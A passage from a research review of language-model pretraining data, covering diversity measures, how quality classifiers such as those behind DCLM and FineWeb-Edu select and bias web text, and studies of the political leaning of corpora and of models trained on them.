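Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for pretraining in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each, selected from Common Crawl in different ways. Their method repeatedly picks documents whose embeddings point in directions that the documents already chosen rarely cover. The documents it selected had a Vendi Score of 204, compared with 187 for an earlier diversity method and 168 for random selection. When each method kept 40% of the documents, average accuracy on seven tests of general language understanding followed the same order, at 48.9%, 48.4% and 47.7%. Selecting text that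 resembled Wikipedia and books made the data much less diverse, and average accuracy was 44.8%.

However, the best result on these tests was 50.2%, from a quality classifier that Ma and colleagues say narrows the range of text. The classifier's model was worse at predicting computer code, needing 2.67 bits per byte against 2.56 for the diversity method (lower is better). Choosing the more diverse corpus would therefore have produced a better model for code but a worse one for general questions. The diversity methods also differ in accuracy by only about half a percentage point, so chance could explain some of the gaps between them.

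*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared diversity measures for post-training data across 53 datasets of example instructions and answers. A new measure called NovelSum correlated most strongly with the performance of the tuned models, for both Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Su and colleagues object in general to validating a diversity measure by its correlation with performance, because the measure may be picking up something other than diversity.

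Experiments with artificial data suggest that the best level of diversity depends partly on how long the developer can train the model. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied the number of sentence templates in which each fact appeared during training. When diversity was very low, some models failed in unfamiliar contexts, and training them longer didn't help. Models trained with high diversity learned the facts more slowly but caught up after 16,000 training steps.

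In *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), French language models trained on text selected for diversity had notably higher training losses than models trained on text selected at random. Varied text is harder to predict, so the higher losses don't show that the models are worse. To compare them fairly, both sets of models must be evaluated on the same test.

Results from medical imaging are less encouraging. Sourget and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays and found that most measures of image diversity were only weakly related to accuracy. Images of men alone had a lower Vendi Score than the full dataset under all three definitions of similarity, yet the classifier trained on them was slightly better. These are image classifiers trained on few positive cases, so the result may not apply to language models.

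A model may write text that is less diverse than its training corpus. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) measured the diversity of both with a relative of the Vendi Score. For one OLMo model, the training data scored 310. The model's own text scored 246 when it always chose the most likely next token and 288 when it sampled tokens in proportion to their probability. A user's sampling settings can therefore change the diversity of the output even if the corpus stays the same.

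### Diversity of viewpoints

All these performance tests concern general ability. Researchers have begun to measure diversity of opinion more directly, but mostly in what models write.

Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims that implied each other. They calculated exp(*H*), where *H* is the Shannon entropy of the groups. Every model's answers were less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the same topics, although newer models were generally more diverse than older ones. The software missed about 14% of the claims that belonged in a group, which inflates the score because it counts paraphrases as separate claims.

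An article that lists 50 arguments for a lower speed limit contains 50 different claims but only one viewpoint. To measure viewpoints, a researcher has to group the claims by the position they support.

*PERSPECTRA* (2026) contains 762 opinions for and against positions on various topics, and each opinion is expanded into several arguments. In one task, a model counts the distinct opinions in a paragraph that combines several of these arguments. This tests whether software can measure variety, not whether it can measure evenness. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) proposes finding perspectives without a fixed list, by grouping recurring aspects of what people write and comparing how often they appear in human and model text.

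*More Is Not More* (2026) applies the Vendi Score and average pairwise difference to opinions that language models generate. As a check, it also splits one set of opinions randomly in half and measures the difference between the halves. A difference between two sources means little unless it is larger than the difference between those halves. The same check would work for two training corpora.

No one appears to have published an effective number of viewpoints for a web-scale corpus. The number would be easy to calculate from the share of documents on each side, which studies of corpora's political composition try to estimate. Each topic would need its own calculation, because if every article on taxes leans left and every article on immigration leans right, the pooled corpus could have two effective sides while each topic has only one.

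Classification errors make a one-sided corpus look more diverse than it is. Suppose 95% of the articles on a topic take one side, and a classifier identifies the side correctly 90% of the time. It will put 86% of the articles on the majority side (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) and 14% on the other. The effective number of sides would appear to be 1.50 instead of 1.22, and most of the articles assigned to the minority side would be misclassified articles from the majority.

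## What do quality classifiers select?

Developers discard the pages that quality classifiers score low, so these classifiers change a corpus, while measures of accuracy and diversity only describe it. A high score means either that a page resembles text that the developers chose, or that a language model would probably rate it highly. The remaining pages are not necessarily more accurate or better written, although the name "quality classifier" suggests that they are.

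### How the filters work

The standard method begins with a reference set, a fairly small collection of text that the developers consider good. They train a classifier to tell this text apart from a random sample of web pages, then use it to score every page in the pool and keep the top fraction, which are the pages that look most like the reference set. The classifier has to be fast enough to score billions of pages, so it usually works from short runs of words or from an embedding.

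OpenAI used a filter of this kind for GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the reference set included Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The developers also kept some low-scoring pages at random, so that the corpus would include text unlike the reference set. Their formula kept a page with score *s* with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, which is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0.

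*The Pile* (2021) copied this method but used a less strict setting because its developers needed more text. The paper reports that this setting kept 23.9% of the documents in their crawl, while GPT-3's would have kept 6.0%. The share of the web that counts as high quality can therefore depend on how much text the developers need.

Li and colleagues tried several reference sets when they built DCLM-Baseline. For each set, they trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents, half from the reference set and half from cleaned web text. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pages the classifier selected. The best reference set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of example instructions and answers, with popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The scores below use the same scale as their test of extraction programs, where 0 is guessing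 and 100 is perfect.

| Reference set | Share of pages kept | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 20% | 38.7 |
| Mixture similar to GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 10% | 34.7 |

Wikipedia, the obvious example of neutral and well-sourced text, was one of the worst reference sets. RefinedWeb, which has no quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale, so selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia may have been no better than using no classifier. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues filtered their own reconstruction of RefinedWeb. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data.

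The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset that Penedo and colleagues selected from FineWeb, imitates the ratings of Meta's Llama 3 70B rather than learning from a reference set. Llama 3 gave pages between 0 and 5 points for educational value. Penedo and colleagues instructed it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They kept pages with a predicted score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. On 50,000 held-out pages, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82%, but this treats Llama 3's ratings as the correct answers.

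DCLM's filter also depends on a language model. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter's reference set as mostly conversations with GPT-4. Both filters therefore select web pages partly because earlier models would rate them highly or because they resemble those models' output.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier is also used to filter corpora other than FineWeb. *IMU-1* (2026) used it to filter text from DCLM-Baseline for a small language model, and raised the threshold from 2.75 to 3.2 for the second stage of training. *Apertus* (2025) trained a family of open multilingual models on FineWeb-Edu and a similar selection from DCLM-Baseline. It did not run its toxicity filter on either dataset, on the grounds that the educational filter was selective enough. In effect, it used the educational score as a toxicity test, although the score was not designed to measure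 toxicity.

### What the score measures

For a classifier with a reference set, we can work out exactly what the score means. Let p_ref be how common documents like this one are in the reference set, and p_web how common they are on the web. If the classifier's training data contain equal numbers of each, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a document came from the reference set:

score = ½p_ref / (½p_ref + ½p_web) = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web).

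Dividing the top and bottom by p_web gives *r* / (*r* + 1), where *r* is the ratio p_ref / p_web. An ideal classifier therefore ranks documents by this ratio rather than by how typical they are of the reference set.

Suppose a worked algebra solution has a p_ref of 0.001 and a p_web of 0.0001, while a news report has a p_ref of 0.004 and a p_web of 0.002. The algebra solution scores 0.91 (0.001 / 0.0011) and the news report 0.67 (0.004 / 0.006). Documents like the news report are four times as common in the reference set, but they are 20 times as common on the web, so the algebra solution ranks higher.

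Keeping the highest-scoring documents can make a corpus less like its reference set. Suppose the web contains only algebra solutions, news reports and blog posts, which make up 1%, 20% and 79% of the web and 10%, 40% and 50% of the reference set. The unfiltered web overlaps with the reference set by 71% (1% algebra, 20% news and 50% blogs). If a filter keeps the top 21% of pages, the result is 5% algebra and 95% news, and the overlap falls to 45%. If it keeps the top 1%, only algebra is left, and the overlap is 10%.

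This formula doesn't apply to FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier predicts a rating instead of telling two collections apart.

### Does filtering bring a corpus closer to its reference set?

Many developers assume that they would train on the reference set itself if it were large enough, and that the filter finds the best available substitute. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They filtered web text with several reference sets and thresholds, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on each result. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where accuracy dropped once the filter became too strict.

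They also measured how well each model predicted the text of the reference set. For a perfect learner, the prediction error is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A rising error therefore suggests that the training text is moving away from the reference set. For every reference set but one, the error fell under mild filtering, then rose as the filter got stricter. For two of them, models trained on strictly filtered text predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text. The exception was the set of test questions from ARC-Easy itself, for which stricter filtering improved both accuracy and prediction.

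The ratio in the formula explains the pattern. Nait Saada and colleagues split one reference set into ten groups by score. As they made the filter stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. Documents in the bottom group resemble ordinary web pages, which the filter removes. The top group was also the most similar to the benchmark questions, which is why benchmark accuracy rose while the overall fit to the reference set got worse.

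In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a reference set large enough to train on. It was the 20% of web pages that scored highest for resemblance to OpenOrca, a collection of questions and model-written answers. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the set as the reference for a second filter, kept the top 1% of pages, and trained a model that reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtered text can be better for training than the reference set. That seems right for this case, but the reference set was loosely filtered web text, so we can't tell from this experiment whether filtered web pages would beat an equally large supply of OpenOrca.

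Classifiers can also pick up accidental features of the reference set. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages, so the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. Dropping the shortest OpenOrca texts before training didn't remove this bias. It disappeared only when the web sample matched the reference set in length.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the filter's scores form a single scale from bad to good. For comparison, they damaged a corpus to different degrees by shuffling the words of some of its documents. Models trained on less damaged versions mostly predicted the more damaged text better than models trained on that text did. Any real scale of quality should show a similar pattern, since clean text is easier to learn from. The filter's scores did not. Models trained on middle-scoring pages did better than those trained on the bottom 30%, but also better than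 those trained on the top 5%, possibly because the middle is more varied.

The models were small, and most of the accuracy results come from one benchmark. The researchers advise using filters mainly to remove bad pages in bulk rather than to find a tiny "golden" subset.

### Whose writing scores highly?

If the people who wrote a filter's reference set differ from the public, the filter can favour people who write like them. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this on a version of the GPT-3 filter that they rebuilt from OpenAI's description, with Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText as the reference set. Their version distinguished reference text from Common Crawl text with 91.7% accuracy. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers, which cover much the same subjects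 in very different places.

Articles scored higher on average if the school was larger or in an area that was wealthier, more urban or better educated. Each effect was modest. In a regression on 968 schools, the average score rose by one percentage point for a 14-point increase in the urban share of the population, a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, or a doubling of home values.

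With these effects combined, the regression predicts a gap of about 11 points between a school in a fully urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000, and a school in a fully rural area where the figures are 20% and $150,000. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample was not random, because every school used the same website template.

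Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling a piece's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

The scores did not reflect factual reliability. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets it had rated low. They found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores (*p* = 0.085). With samples this large, that result also implies that a filter using these scores would have removed reliable and unreliable news at nearly the same rate, within about two percentage points, whatever threshold a developer chose.

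The scores agreed poorly with other human judgements too. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, their correlation with the examiners' marks was only 0.12, and they depended far more on which question the student had answered. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored very well, whereas those about whether to travel in a group scored badly, perhaps because they contained more personal experience. Pulitzer Prize-winning poems and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and lower than a collection of self-published fiction.

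*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 10.3 million websites. It extracted people's interests, occupations and locations from the sites' "about" pages, then tested six quality filters and four programs that identify English. One of the filters was the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier. Keeping only its highest-scoring 10% of all pages would keep 27% of those from news and media sites. Removing only the lowest-scoring 10% would remove 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors.

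The topics a classifier favoured depended on its reference set. A classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia text favoured research, film and music, while one trained on pages linked from Reddit favoured news, writing and software. Lucy and colleagues conclude that some of these classifiers work largely as topic filters.

They also found that pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, though the relationship was small. Contrary to what one might expect, the filters generally favoured individuals over organisations, and a country's scores had no significant relationship with its gross domestic product. CLD2, one of the programs that identify English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed another English test. Some of the removed pages contained several languages,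 and others were English pages full of foreign names.

No one appears to have repeated the school newspaper test on the classifiers behind DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu. The closest evidence comes from Penedo and colleagues, who compared a model trained on FineWeb-Edu with one trained on FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu model was worse at predicting tweets in African American English, but it was also worse on Reddit and 4chan, so the cause may be informal writing in general more than dialect.

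The older result may not hold for newer classifiers. Explain Like I'm Five posts are chattier than newspaper articles, so DCLM's filter may score casual writing higher than GPT-3's did. FineWeb-Edu's classifier might give reliable news outlets higher scores because they explain more, or it might score them no differently from unreliable ones. The test on news outlets would be easy to repeat, since the list of outlets and the newer classifiers are public.

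### Can a page pass by sounding like an encyclopedia?

Changing a page's style can raise its score without adding any information. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a large language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia and to change only the presentation. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59 with Nvidia's. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 subject areas they checked.

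At the usual threshold of 3, between 5% and 7% of pages failed originally but passed after rewriting. The paper's body gives over 7% for one of Nvidia's classifiers and 6% for FineWeb-Edu's, but its abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu's. Either figure for FineWeb-Edu's classifier is large, given that FineWeb-Edu contains only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

Part of the increase may be justified, because a rewrite that drops the menus and puts the facts in a sensible order could be better for learning. The rewriting model may also have added or lost information on some pages, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that its output must contain inaccuracies.

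They also wanted to know whether the fault lay with the small classifier or the large model whose ratings it imitates. Three people rated each of 100 pages under the instructions that Penedo and colleagues had given to Llama 3. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that the large model's ratings are too high. But the researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed the most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be much smaller. The raters were master's students on a language processing course, and teachers might have given different ratings.

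Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people could exploit this weakness to get their own material into training corpora. A false claim in encyclopedic prose may be more likely to pass the filter than a true claim in a forum post.

### How filters change topics and formats

Wettig and colleagues measured how two current filters change the make-up of a corpus. They used small models, trained to imitate a very large one, to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections.

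Both filters increased the shares of science, health, history and politics, and also of tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. FineWeb-Edu's filter changed the topics more. DCLM's kept far more text about entertainment and games, along with more comment sections and creative writing. Penedo and colleagues found similar shifts when they compared FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb. Text about education and history became more common, and text about business, entertainment and travel less so. (The effect of such shifts on the political content of a corpus is a separate question.)

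To find out how much these shifts matter, Wettig and colleagues kept each filter's proportions of topics and formats but chose the pages within each category at random. They then trained models with about a billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on nine benchmarks.

| Training text | Average accuracy | Share of the filter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned web text, no quality filter | 51.6% | – |
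| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2% | 100% |
| Random pages in the same proportions | 53.8% | 84% |
| DCLM filter | 55.1% | 100% |
| Random pages in the same proportions | 52.8% | 35% |

Most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter on these tests thus comes from selecting more pages about science and similar subjects, rather than better pages on each subject. DCLM's filter seems to do more to select the better pages within a topic. But the 24 topics are broad, so its remaining gain could come partly from shifts inside a topic, for example from gadget reviews to physics.

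Differences in how corpora were selected can be detected in individual passages. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small model to identify which corpus a passage came from. It distinguished C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for random guessing, even though the developers of all three selected text with similar rules instead of quality classifiers. When the options were DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu and one of five other corpora, accuracy ranged from 84.6% to 94.1%, depending on the third corpus.

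Part of that increase comes from formatting, not from the quality classifiers. The program that extracted DCLM-Baseline's text often puts blank lines between sentences, which makes the corpus's passages easy to spot. Formatting also helps distinguish other corpora. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and similar features, accuracy at telling C4 from FineWeb fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. That is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the two corpora also differ in their words and subjects. Two machine learning researchers who tried the same task on the original text reached only 63%, so a curator who reads a few samples from two corpora could easily and wrongly conclude that they are interchangeable.

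The traces also affect what models learn. Mansour and Heckel trained a small model on each of seven corpora and tested it on Paloma, a collection of text from many sources, including Twitter, Reddit and academic papers. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. The FineWeb-Edu model had the worst perplexity, at 66.3, and the DCLM-Baseline model had the best, at 42.2. A model trained on the same amount of text, mixed equally from all seven corpora, did slightly better, at 41.2. The effect of quality filtering on how well a model predicts varied text therefore depends heavily on the filter, and filtering doesn't always make predictions worse.

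### Do the filters achieve what developers want?

In response to most of these criticisms, developers can say that they designed the filters to raise benchmark scores and that the filters do so. Penedo and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, DCLM's filter raised a smaller model's benchmark score from 27.5 to 30.2. It beat six other model-based or link-based methods, including one that asked a language model whether each page would be helpful. Selecting pages by PageRank, Google's measure of popularity, reduced the score to 26.1.

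Leaked test questions don't explain the gains from filtering. Li and colleagues removed passages that matched questions from MMLU and from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and trained the model again. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag.

Quality scores therefore have some predictive validity, and calling them "benchmark usefulness" scores would raise few objections. Problems arise when people take the word "quality" literally, or when a developer relies on the filter to remove something it was never tested on.

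Even on benchmarks, a filter's benefit depends on the test. In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu's filter raised MMLU accuracy from 30.3% to 34.3% but lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 57.5% to 56.0%. The best topic mixture they found for MMLU had much more science, while the best for HellaSwag had more text about hobbies, fashion and beauty. Penedo and colleagues chose their threshold of 3 as a compromise between knowledge tests and tests like HellaSwag. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that no reference set was best for every task.

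The benefit also depends on the language. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compared filters for German web text. Filtering with a classifier trained on translated DCLM examples improved the model, but using one based on FineWeb-Edu's criteria for educational text did no better than leaving the corpus unfiltered.

In an early experiment, aggressive filtering made language models perform worse, as Gururangan and colleagues report. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes the models, which had 1.3 billion parameters and were each trained on 40 gigabytes of text from a GPT-3-style filter at one of six levels of strictness. The choice of reference set may explain the result, since the filter selected pages that resembled OpenWebText2, which later did worst in Li and colleagues' comparison of reference sets. A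 shortage of text can't explain it, because every model got the same amount.

Some developers have avoided classifiers. *Dolma* (2024) cites earlier arguments against them and describes a corpus filtered instead by rules about punctuation, length and repetition. It reports that these rules barely changed the proportions of text that another program rated as more or less like Wikipedia, which suggests that rules and model-based filters detect different things. But the same institute did use a quality classifier for a later model, Olmo 3.

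Developers can control the mixture of topics when they use a filter. Wettig and colleagues first fixed the share of each topic and format, then used the filter to choose the best-scoring pages within each. This raised the average accuracy of the FineWeb-Edu model from 54.2% to 56.2%, and its HellaSwag accuracy from 56.0% to 62.5%. In principle, a curator could do the same with other categories, such as the reliability rating of a page's source. The filter could then raise benchmark scores without changing the balance between those categories.

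## Which political views do corpora contain, and do models trained on them share them?

Quality filters change how much political text a corpus contains, but the amount of political text doesn't show which views it expresses. To find out, researchers have to classify individual documents by political leaning. They can then check whether a model trained on the corpus expresses the same views.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to do both. Its latest version, from 2026, covers three families of open models, chosen because their training data hardly overlap. Falcon 2's corpus is RefinedWeb and Pythia's is The Pile. Olmo 3 was pretrained on Dolma 3 for the first 90% of the computation and on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered corpus, for the last 10%.

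### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues drew random samples of 200,000 to 500,000 documents from each pretraining corpus. They left out collections of code and mathematics, then removed documents that weren't in English. They also analysed two sets of Olmo 3's post-training data, one containing example dialogues and the other recording which answers people or models preferred.

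Two language models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They were prompted to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), agreement with party positions, and what the document emphasises or omits. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label was used. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label was used. "Neutral" covers both non-political documents, such as recipes and software manuals, and balanced or centrist political writing.

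The last column of the table converts each ratio into the effective number of sides, which is 2 for an even split.

| Dataset | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Effective sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 1.94 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 1.85 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Olmo 3 example dialogues | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 1.49 |
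| Olmo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 1.61 |

About 5.4% of pretraining documents and 2.5% of post-training documents lean politically left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, though the pretraining corpora still have more than 1.8 effective sides, where 2 would be an even split.

Sampling error is small because the samples are large. For Dolma 3, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.73 to 1.82. This interval doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes. The study also counts documents, and the ratio in tokens could differ if one side's documents are longer.

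The high ratios in the post-training data may partly reflect safety training. One common topic in the example dialogues has keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "respect", and a reply that declines to repeat a stereotype could count as support for minority rights. Civil rights and minority protections accounted for 58% of all the positions that Ceron and colleagues found in the older example dialogues for OLMo 2, compared with 26% in RefinedWeb. The preference data are harder to interpret because each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, so a left-leaning text could train the model either to write such text or to avoid it.

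### How classifier errors change the ratio

Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on two sets of documents that people had labelled. The first contained 2,923 articles from major American news outlets. The classifier found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones.

For the second set, two annotators read 200 documents from Dolma and recorded whether each supported or opposed eight policies. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65, ranging from 0.48 for cuts in public spending to 0.89 for environmental protection. One annotator belonged to the research team and also settled the disagreements. The researchers then kept only the documents whose positions were all left-leaning (81 documents) or all right-leaning (64). The classifier identified 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones.

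In both tests, the classifier's errors made the text look less left-leaning than it was. The reported precision and recall imply that it labelled about 68 of the Dolma documents left and 67 right, a left-to-right ratio of 1.01 when the true ratio was 1.27. For the news articles, the ratio was about 1.4 instead of 1.8.

However, the Dolma test contained no neutral documents, so it doesn't show how often the classifier mislabels neutral ones as left or right. This matters because about 95% of the documents in a corpus are neutral. If 40 of 1,000 documents leaned left, 20 leaned right and 940 were neutral, a classifier that mislabeled 1% of the neutral documents as left and another 1% as right would wrongly add 9.4 documents to each side.

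- It labels 41.8 documents left (40 × 0.81 + 9.4).
- It labels 27.2 documents right (20 × 0.89 + 9.4).

The measured ratio is 1.54, although the true ratio is 2.0. The measured ratio would be 2.35 if the classifier misread 1% of neutral documents as left and none as right, and 1.19 if it misread 1% as right and none as left.

Such errors could greatly change the size of the ratios, but they probably don't account for the whole imbalance. For Dolma 3 to be evenly split, the share of neutral documents misread as left-leaning would have to exceed the share misread as right-leaning by at least 1.7 percentage points. The real error rates may also be lower than in the example. The classifier labelled only 0.36% of the example dialogues right-leaning, so it can't have misread much more than 0.36% of the neutral ones that way, though web pages may be harder to classify. Researchers could settle the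 question by having people check a few hundred random documents with each label.

### Checking the result with news outlets

As a second check, Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses to 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb's documents and right-leaning outlets 0.22%, or about six times as many from the left. This is weaker support than it seems, because the list has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. The average left-leaning outlet supplied about 1.6 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one. Moreover, the study counted an outlet as left-leaning if more of its articles leaned left than right, even if most were neutral.

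*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and got a different result for FineWeb. In FineWeb's first release from 2020, strongly partisan sources on the right supplied 19.3% of the text, and those on the left supplied 18.9%. By 2025, the shares were 24.8% and 22.4%, so the right's small lead by this measure had grown from 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. These are presumably shares of the text from rated outlets, since strongly partisan outlets can't supply over 40% of a web corpus.

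These findings don't necessarily conflict, because strongly partisan news sites could lean slightly right as a group while blogs, charities, universities and mainstream newspapers lean left. Anyone claiming that the web leans left or right therefore needs to specify which documents they mean.

The change since 2020 also shows that a measurement of one year's crawl can go out of date. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler in 2025, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. FineWeb's text comes from Common Crawl's crawler, but if the outlets treat that crawler similarly, the left-leaning and right-leaning shares would both rise.

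### Positions on separate issues

A left-to-right ratio combines many disputes, so Ceron and colleagues also measured stances on eight policies. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. Its average precision was 78% and its average recall 84%. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus's stance score is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*).

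The score is 1 if all the documents that take a position support the policy, 0 if equal numbers support and oppose it, and −1 if they all oppose it. The table gives the scores for two corpora, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Policy | Supporting (RefinedWeb) | Opposing (RefinedWeb) | RefinedWeb score | The Pile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
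| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| More social welfare | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy (alliances, trade) | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.47 |

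The study counts support for the first four policies and opposition to the last four as left-leaning, so both corpora lean left on all eight. But the imbalance varies widely. For example, RefinedWeb is almost evenly split on migration, with 1.99 effective sides, but has only 1.66 on environmental protection. A curator who used the overall ratio to correct the corpus would probably overcorrect on migration and undercorrect on the environment.

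*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee et al., 2026) studied 15 topics in C4. A language model rated each document several times from different political perspectives, in case its rating depended on the perspective it took. The study found that the text leaned strongly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, but was relatively balanced on economic topics.

The social results match those of Ceron and colleagues, but the economic ones don't, since documents opposing free markets outnumber those supporting them by almost three to one in RefinedWeb. Different corpora or different definitions could explain this. For example, an article that criticises one company's monopoly might count as opposition to "free markets" in one study and as neutral on "the economy" in another.

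### Do the models give the same answers?

To measure the models' opinions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated and an inverted version. They then combined each version with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers into a stance score from −1 to 1 for each of the eight policies.

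They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each model's eight scores and those of its training data. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after pretraining | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after pretraining | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
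| Olmo 3 after training on dialogues | Example dialogues | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after training on preferences | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final version | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, which Ceron and colleagues call very strong. Pythia's result isn't statistically significant, which they attribute to its many invalid answers. The confidence intervals are wide because each correlation is based on only eight policies. Five of the seven results come from versions of a single model, so they are far from independent.

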